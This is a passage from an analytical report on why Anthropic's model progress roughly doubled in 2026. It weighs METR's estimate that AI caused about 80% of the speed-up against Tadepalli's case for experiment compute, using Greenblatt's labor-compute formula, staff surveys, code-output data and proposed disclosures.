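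### Which beliefs the experiments overturned

METR's first trial showed that people can misjudge from experience whether AI is speeding them up. The developers knew their software well and recorded their own times, yet they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Workers in METR's 2026 survey recalled a 1.3x gain in the value of their work from the same period. Both findings could be right, because the groups did different work and the survey measured value rather than speed. But METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value, which makes the findings harder to reconcile.

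The size of the error is much less certain than its existence. METR knows of no other study that both surveyed and timed the same people, and this one had only 16 participants, using tools that are now old, so nobody can correct a 2026 survey by subtracting 40 points from its answers. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or people who study productivity, who might judge more accurately than the workers. This fits the manager survey that Cunningham and colleagues propose, though no one has yet tested whether managers are more accurate.

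TasteVal weakens the view that AI can write code but can't decide which experiments are worth running, because AI now makes those decisions better than the best of a few experts on small tasks with clear scores. In Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters for the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress he helped build, research taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch index, a rate set by judgment. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measured a doubling every 4.6 points. With their figure, the model's probability that better taste alone sets off an accelerating loop rises from 51% to 88%. But their interval, 3.1 to 8.8 points, includes Kokotajlo's figure, and the calculation assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments.

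No experiment has tested researchers' guesses about compute. The people Forethought interviewed disagreed mostly about small experiments, and neither METR nor Jaffe and Sherburn varied the scale of the experiments, so all five of the interviewees' answers are still possible.

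## Why Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026, a worked case

Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and the company let METR study the reasons from inside. Nobody could rerun that year with fewer chips or without AI's help, so explanations of the speed-up rely on a measured trend, interviews, staff surveys and a formula for combining labor with compute. METR credited AI with most of the speed-up, while Tadepalli, starting from METR's numbers, credited it with less than half.

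### What METR measured

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers at Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepts no pay for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

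The main measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link Epoch's data to the internal benchmarks, so nobody can compare AECI scores directly with Epoch's.

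METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

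The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the pooled figure is a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress. The choice between the two figures matters about as much as any later step in the argument, because it determines how large a speed-up needs explaining.

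The estimated speed-up also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Most forecasts had been lower; Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

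### What stands behind the 80%

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, an 80% share would mean that AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2.

Outsiders can't follow the reasoning from the evidence to the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but its positive reasons for crediting AI are missing. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

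Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were still quite uncertain about it. The 80% figure is therefore an expert judgment, like the answers to the thought experiments about scarce inputs, but the people who made it had seen far better data.

METR also said little publicly about experiment compute. The best available account is Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's reply. According to it, METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Experiment compute could still have contributed much of the progress so far, because a company that can buy all the chips its experiments need has no bottleneck there, even if its progress depends on buying them.

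Some of the staff Tadepalli quotes did mention compute. One said people could now try ten ideas and see which worked. Another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code."

### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt proposed the formula that both sides of the argument use in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

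research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both inputs are measured relative to their old levels, and compute means experiment compute. The formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, with σ = 1 and slightly more weight on labor. Greenblatt thinks it holds roughly for increases of less than 30x. Because the exponents add up to 1, progress becomes X times as fast when staff and experiment compute both become X times as effective.

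The labor in the formula is what Greenblatt calls serial labor acceleration. This is how many times faster every employee would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding, for Anthropic to do as well without AI as it does now with it.

Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger Anthropic's staff would have to be, with the same mix of skills, to make the same progress without AI. A parallel acceleration of a given size speeds up progress much less than a serial one of the same size, which measures speed instead of headcount. If duplicated work makes effective labor grow only as the square root of headcount, a fourfold parallel acceleration is equivalent to a twofold serial one.

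People also quote two looser measures. One is how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which includes tasks that nobody would have attempted by hand. The other is the share of the work that AI does. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, but this does not make the staff five times as fast, because people still have to choose, explain and check the work.

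Greenblatt considers a serial acceleration of 4x with no extra compute, which multiplies research progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. He assumes that algorithms supply two thirds of overall AI progress and that larger training runs, which the staff do not speed up, supply the rest. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75x. Doubling overall progress requires research progress of 2.5x, and so a serial acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3x.

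He also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.3, staff who work four times as fast speed up research progress 1.5x and overall progress 1.34x, and doubling overall progress would take staff who work 21 times as fast. With 0.7, staff who work four times as fast speed up research progress 2.6x and overall progress 2.1x, and doubling overall progress would take staff who work only 3.7 times as fast.

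The result also depends on the weight given to algorithms. With the 42% share for algorithms from the start of this report, speeding up staff fourfold speeds up overall progress only 1.5x, and doubling overall progress requires speeding up staff ninefold.

### How much faster the staff became

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the median employee surveyed estimated a fourfold gain in output. It also said that AI had fallen well short of doubling overall progress, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic observed. If the surveyed gain was a serial acceleration, Anthropic expected staff working 40 times as fast to raise progress only 2x. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.4x for the same speedup. It gives 2x only if the labor exponent is about 0.25, which is lower than any value he considers plausible.

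Greenblatt's explanation is that the survey didn't measure serial acceleration, and he complains that Anthropic hadn't published the question. His own guess was 1.55x. METR (2026) had already criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options, poor framing and a missing response that Anthropic had counted as negative. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

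Informally reported speedups have risen a great deal since. Cotra cites Anthropic staff who put the speedup from their newest internal models at about 12x, which she notes agrees with her own estimate of 10x. The agreement is limited support for her estimate, because by the formula a 12x serial acceleration should have nearly tripled overall progress. Her estimate accounts for this by assuming that ideas have become harder to find.

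Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that if coding was half of researchers' work and AI sped up nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function for coding and other work would give an overall productivity gain of 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

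Kwa found that this estimate barely depends on how well coding can replace other research work. If the two are complements (σ = 0.5), researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. Coding's share of their time falls from 50% to 17%, so an eightfold rise in code output means that AI made coding 23 times as fast per hour. If the two are substitutes (σ = 2), coding's share rises to 83%, and AI made coding only 4.8 times as fast. The researcher's overall gain is 2.75x in the first case and 2.91x in the second. The two gains are close partly by luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to σ when output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

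Kwa's result also limits σ from below. At σ = 0, output of code could at most double, since researchers would have no use for more code without more of everything else. (This σ is for coding against other research work, and does not bear on whether researchers can replace chips.)

The weak assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, though the uncertainty interval is wide. Dividing the increase in code by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times the old amount and a gain of about 2x for researchers. Without that adjustment, the gain is 2.83x, or 2.3x to 2.7x if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x from coding agents alone. He doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level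 in a single quarter, when AI was already writing most of the code.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a randomized test of newer models that doesn't rely on surveys or line counts. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8x. Because everyone used AI on the same task, participants couldn't hold back the tasks where AI helps most, as developers did in METR's earlier trial. But the 1.8x compares one model with the next on a single task with a clear score, so it shows how quickly AI's help is growing, not how large it is in total.

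The table converts these estimates to overall progress, with experiment compute unchanged:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of staff | Labor exponent 0.3 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| Kwa, from code output, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5x | 1.21x | 1.44x | 1.60x |
| Anthropic's survey, March 2026 | 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |
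| Informal staff reports, November 2026 | 12x | 1.74x | 2.95x | 4.13x |

Kwa's estimate, the most careful of the four, is below the 1.9x that METR measured, whichever exponent is right. The staff may have become much faster between the second quarter and October, as the trial of Fable 5 suggests. Anthropic may also have given them more chips.

### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

A company whose researchers become more productive should buy more compute for experiments, because it can then use each chip to test more or better ideas. Tadepalli argues that this response accounts for much of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026. In Greenblatt's formula, one more unit of compute (E) adds 0.45 × (L/E)^0.55 to research progress, where L is labor. A company should keep buying compute until that gain, times the value of progress, equals the price of compute. If value and price stay the same,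 L/E must also stay the same. So when AI makes the staff four times as fast, the company should use four times as much compute for experiments.

Research progress then rises 4x. Labor contributes 4^0.55, or 2.14x, and compute contributes 4^0.45, or 1.87x. On a logarithmic scale, AI's effect on the staff accounts for 55% of the rise and compute for 45%, and this split is the same for any speed-up. If we apply it to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%, and the remaining 20% is unexplained.

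How much faster the staff must have become depends on whether experiment compute also grew. If AI explains 80% of a doubling, overall progress rose 1.8x and research progress rose 2.2x. Without extra compute, the staff would have to be 4.2 times as fast. If experiment compute grew in proportion to their speed, they would only have to be 2.2 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate from code. This gives some support to Tadepalli's view, although Kwa's figure is from some months earlier.

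His calculation assumes that Anthropic could buy any amount of compute at a constant cost. Additional chips may cost more, or may have to come from training runs and paying customers. Suppose that the cost of the last unit rises by a fixed factor each time the company doubles its experiment compute. The formula then gives these shares when the staff become four times as fast:

| Rise in marginal cost with each doubling | Experiment compute grows | AI's part of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
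|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4x | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15x | 2.8x | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5x | 2.0x | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5x | 1.5x | 81% | 64% |
| 4x | 1.35x | 85% | 68% |

The third column agrees with the threshold in Barlark's summary, where AI reaches 80% only if marginal cost rises about 2.5x with each doubling. Tadepalli considers that extreme. A rise that steep would support METR's figure if the 80% meant AI's direct effect alone, because compute would then have to account for all of the other 20%, leaving nothing for any other cause.

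But his headline is fragile too, because AI's share stays below half only if marginal cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. A rise that large is plausible, since rents on H100 chips rose by almost 40% in five months during the 2026 shortage, though a rise in the market price isn't the same as the extra cost to a single buyer who doubles its order. If marginal cost did rise by more than that, "somewhat more than half" would summarize Tadepalli's own model better than "less than half".

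Complementarity has the opposite effect. If σ is below 1, faster staff make additional chips more valuable than the formula assumes, so the company should pay more for them. According to Barlark, AI's share of the joint effect then stays under 75% even if marginal cost rises fourfold with each doubling. The staff's remarks about compute are consistent with σ below 1, but nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for AI research.

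Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute to its researchers. For AI to account for 80% of the speedup, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment, on a logarithmic scale, after a full year. If its staff were four times as fast, that would mean giving them 1.5 times the experiment compute instead of 4 times. Tadepalli would be shocked if leading AI companies didn't think every month about how to allocate compute.

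Spending data offer some support. At the average growth rate since 2023 that Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, spending would have doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but it more than tripled. These figures include the chips that serve customers, and Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, so its experiments may have received little of the increase. Anthropic could also have bought some of the rest simply because it had more money, whether or not AI had made its researchers faster.

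Anthropic's budgets don't support splitting the exponents 90 to 10 in favor of labor, as a defender of METR could do to put AI's share of the acceleration at 72%. Staff made up at most 41% of the company's combined spending on staff and R&D compute in 2025. By the cost-share rule, AI would then account for a third of the acceleration and compute for nearly half. That probably gives labor too little weight, because some of the R&D compute runs Claude as a researcher and so belongs with labor.

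### What started the acceleration and what carried it

METR and Tadepalli may agree on all the facts. Tadepalli suggests that METR counted the additional compute as an effect of AI, since it was only worth buying once AI had made the researchers faster. If so, METR was explaining what triggered the additional progress, while Tadepalli was asking which input produced it.

The formula shows how far apart the answers are. Suppose that the staff and the experiment compute both became 2.2 times as effective, so that overall progress ran at 1.8x its old pace:

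- Without AI, Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the additional compute, and progress would have stayed at 1x.
- With AI but only the old amount of experiment compute, progress would have run at 1.36x.
- With the additional compute but no help from AI, it would have run at 1.28x.

Removing AI and everything it prompted eliminates the whole gain of 0.8, while removing only the additional compute eliminates 0.44, or 55% of the gain. As with ablations, the credit an input gets depends on what else the analyst removes at the same time.

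A forecaster who wants to know whether better AI will keep speeding up research needs the first answer and an estimate of how long Anthropic can keep adding chips. A regulator considering a cap on research compute needs the second answer, because the cap would be more effective if compute's contribution is large. METR's statement that experiment compute will not be a bottleneck within a year would not reassure that regulator, because a cap would create the bottleneck.

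METR's 80% figure describes the acceleration still under way in October 2026. The original cause is less clear. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, so the 80% does not explain why progress first departed from its trend.

The distinction affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Overall progress must reach, or Anthropic must expect it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But if compute bought in response to AI counts as a separate input, Anthropic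 may not meet the second condition.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the company's private estimate was just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

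### What Anthropic could publish

The most useful number would be experiment compute in each quarter since early 2024, compared with its trend before AI began to help. Only growth above that trend counts toward the acceleration, because growth at the old rate was already part of the old pace. Anthropic could publish the ratio of actual compute to trend without revealing how many chips it has, which would address part of its concern about helping competitors.

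If METR is right that AI and its consequences explain 80% of a doubling, each possible ratio implies a different split:

| Experiment compute relative to its old trend | Implied speed-up of staff | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 4.2x | 80% | 0% |
| 1.5x | 3.0x | 62% | 18% |
| 2.2x | 2.2x | 44% | 36% |
| 3x | 1.7x | 30% | 50% |

A careful survey or trial could check the second column by measuring how much faster the staff had become. If experiment compute was on its old trend and the staff were only twice as fast, either something else contributed or the acceleration was nearer 1.4x than 2x.

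Anthropic has begun to publish such figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company. A single snapshot of compute allocation can't show a departure from trend, so the figures would have to go back to 2024. They should also separate chips that run experiments from chips that run Claude as a researcher, because otherwise more AI labor would look like more experiment compute.

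Marginal cost is harder to observe, but Anthropic knows how much revenue it gives up for each chip it moves from customers to researchers. If Anthropic published how that revenue per chip changed over the year, readers could tell which row of the marginal-cost table applies.

Greenblatt asks for the exact wording of the survey question and how long people spent answering it. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different notions of speed-up and have thought about AI forecasting than from a representative sample, and he would prefer that an outside party ask them. Publishing separate answers for serial and parallel acceleration would at least show whether the staff's 12x belongs in the formula.

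None of this would test the exponents, which can't be estimated from the figures for staff and compute if both rose together. An extension of METR's fixed-task trial could test them. Participants would all use the same model on the same research problem, and METR would randomly give some of them several times as much compute for experiments. The gain from the extra compute would directly measure the exponent on compute, at least for small problems with clear scores.
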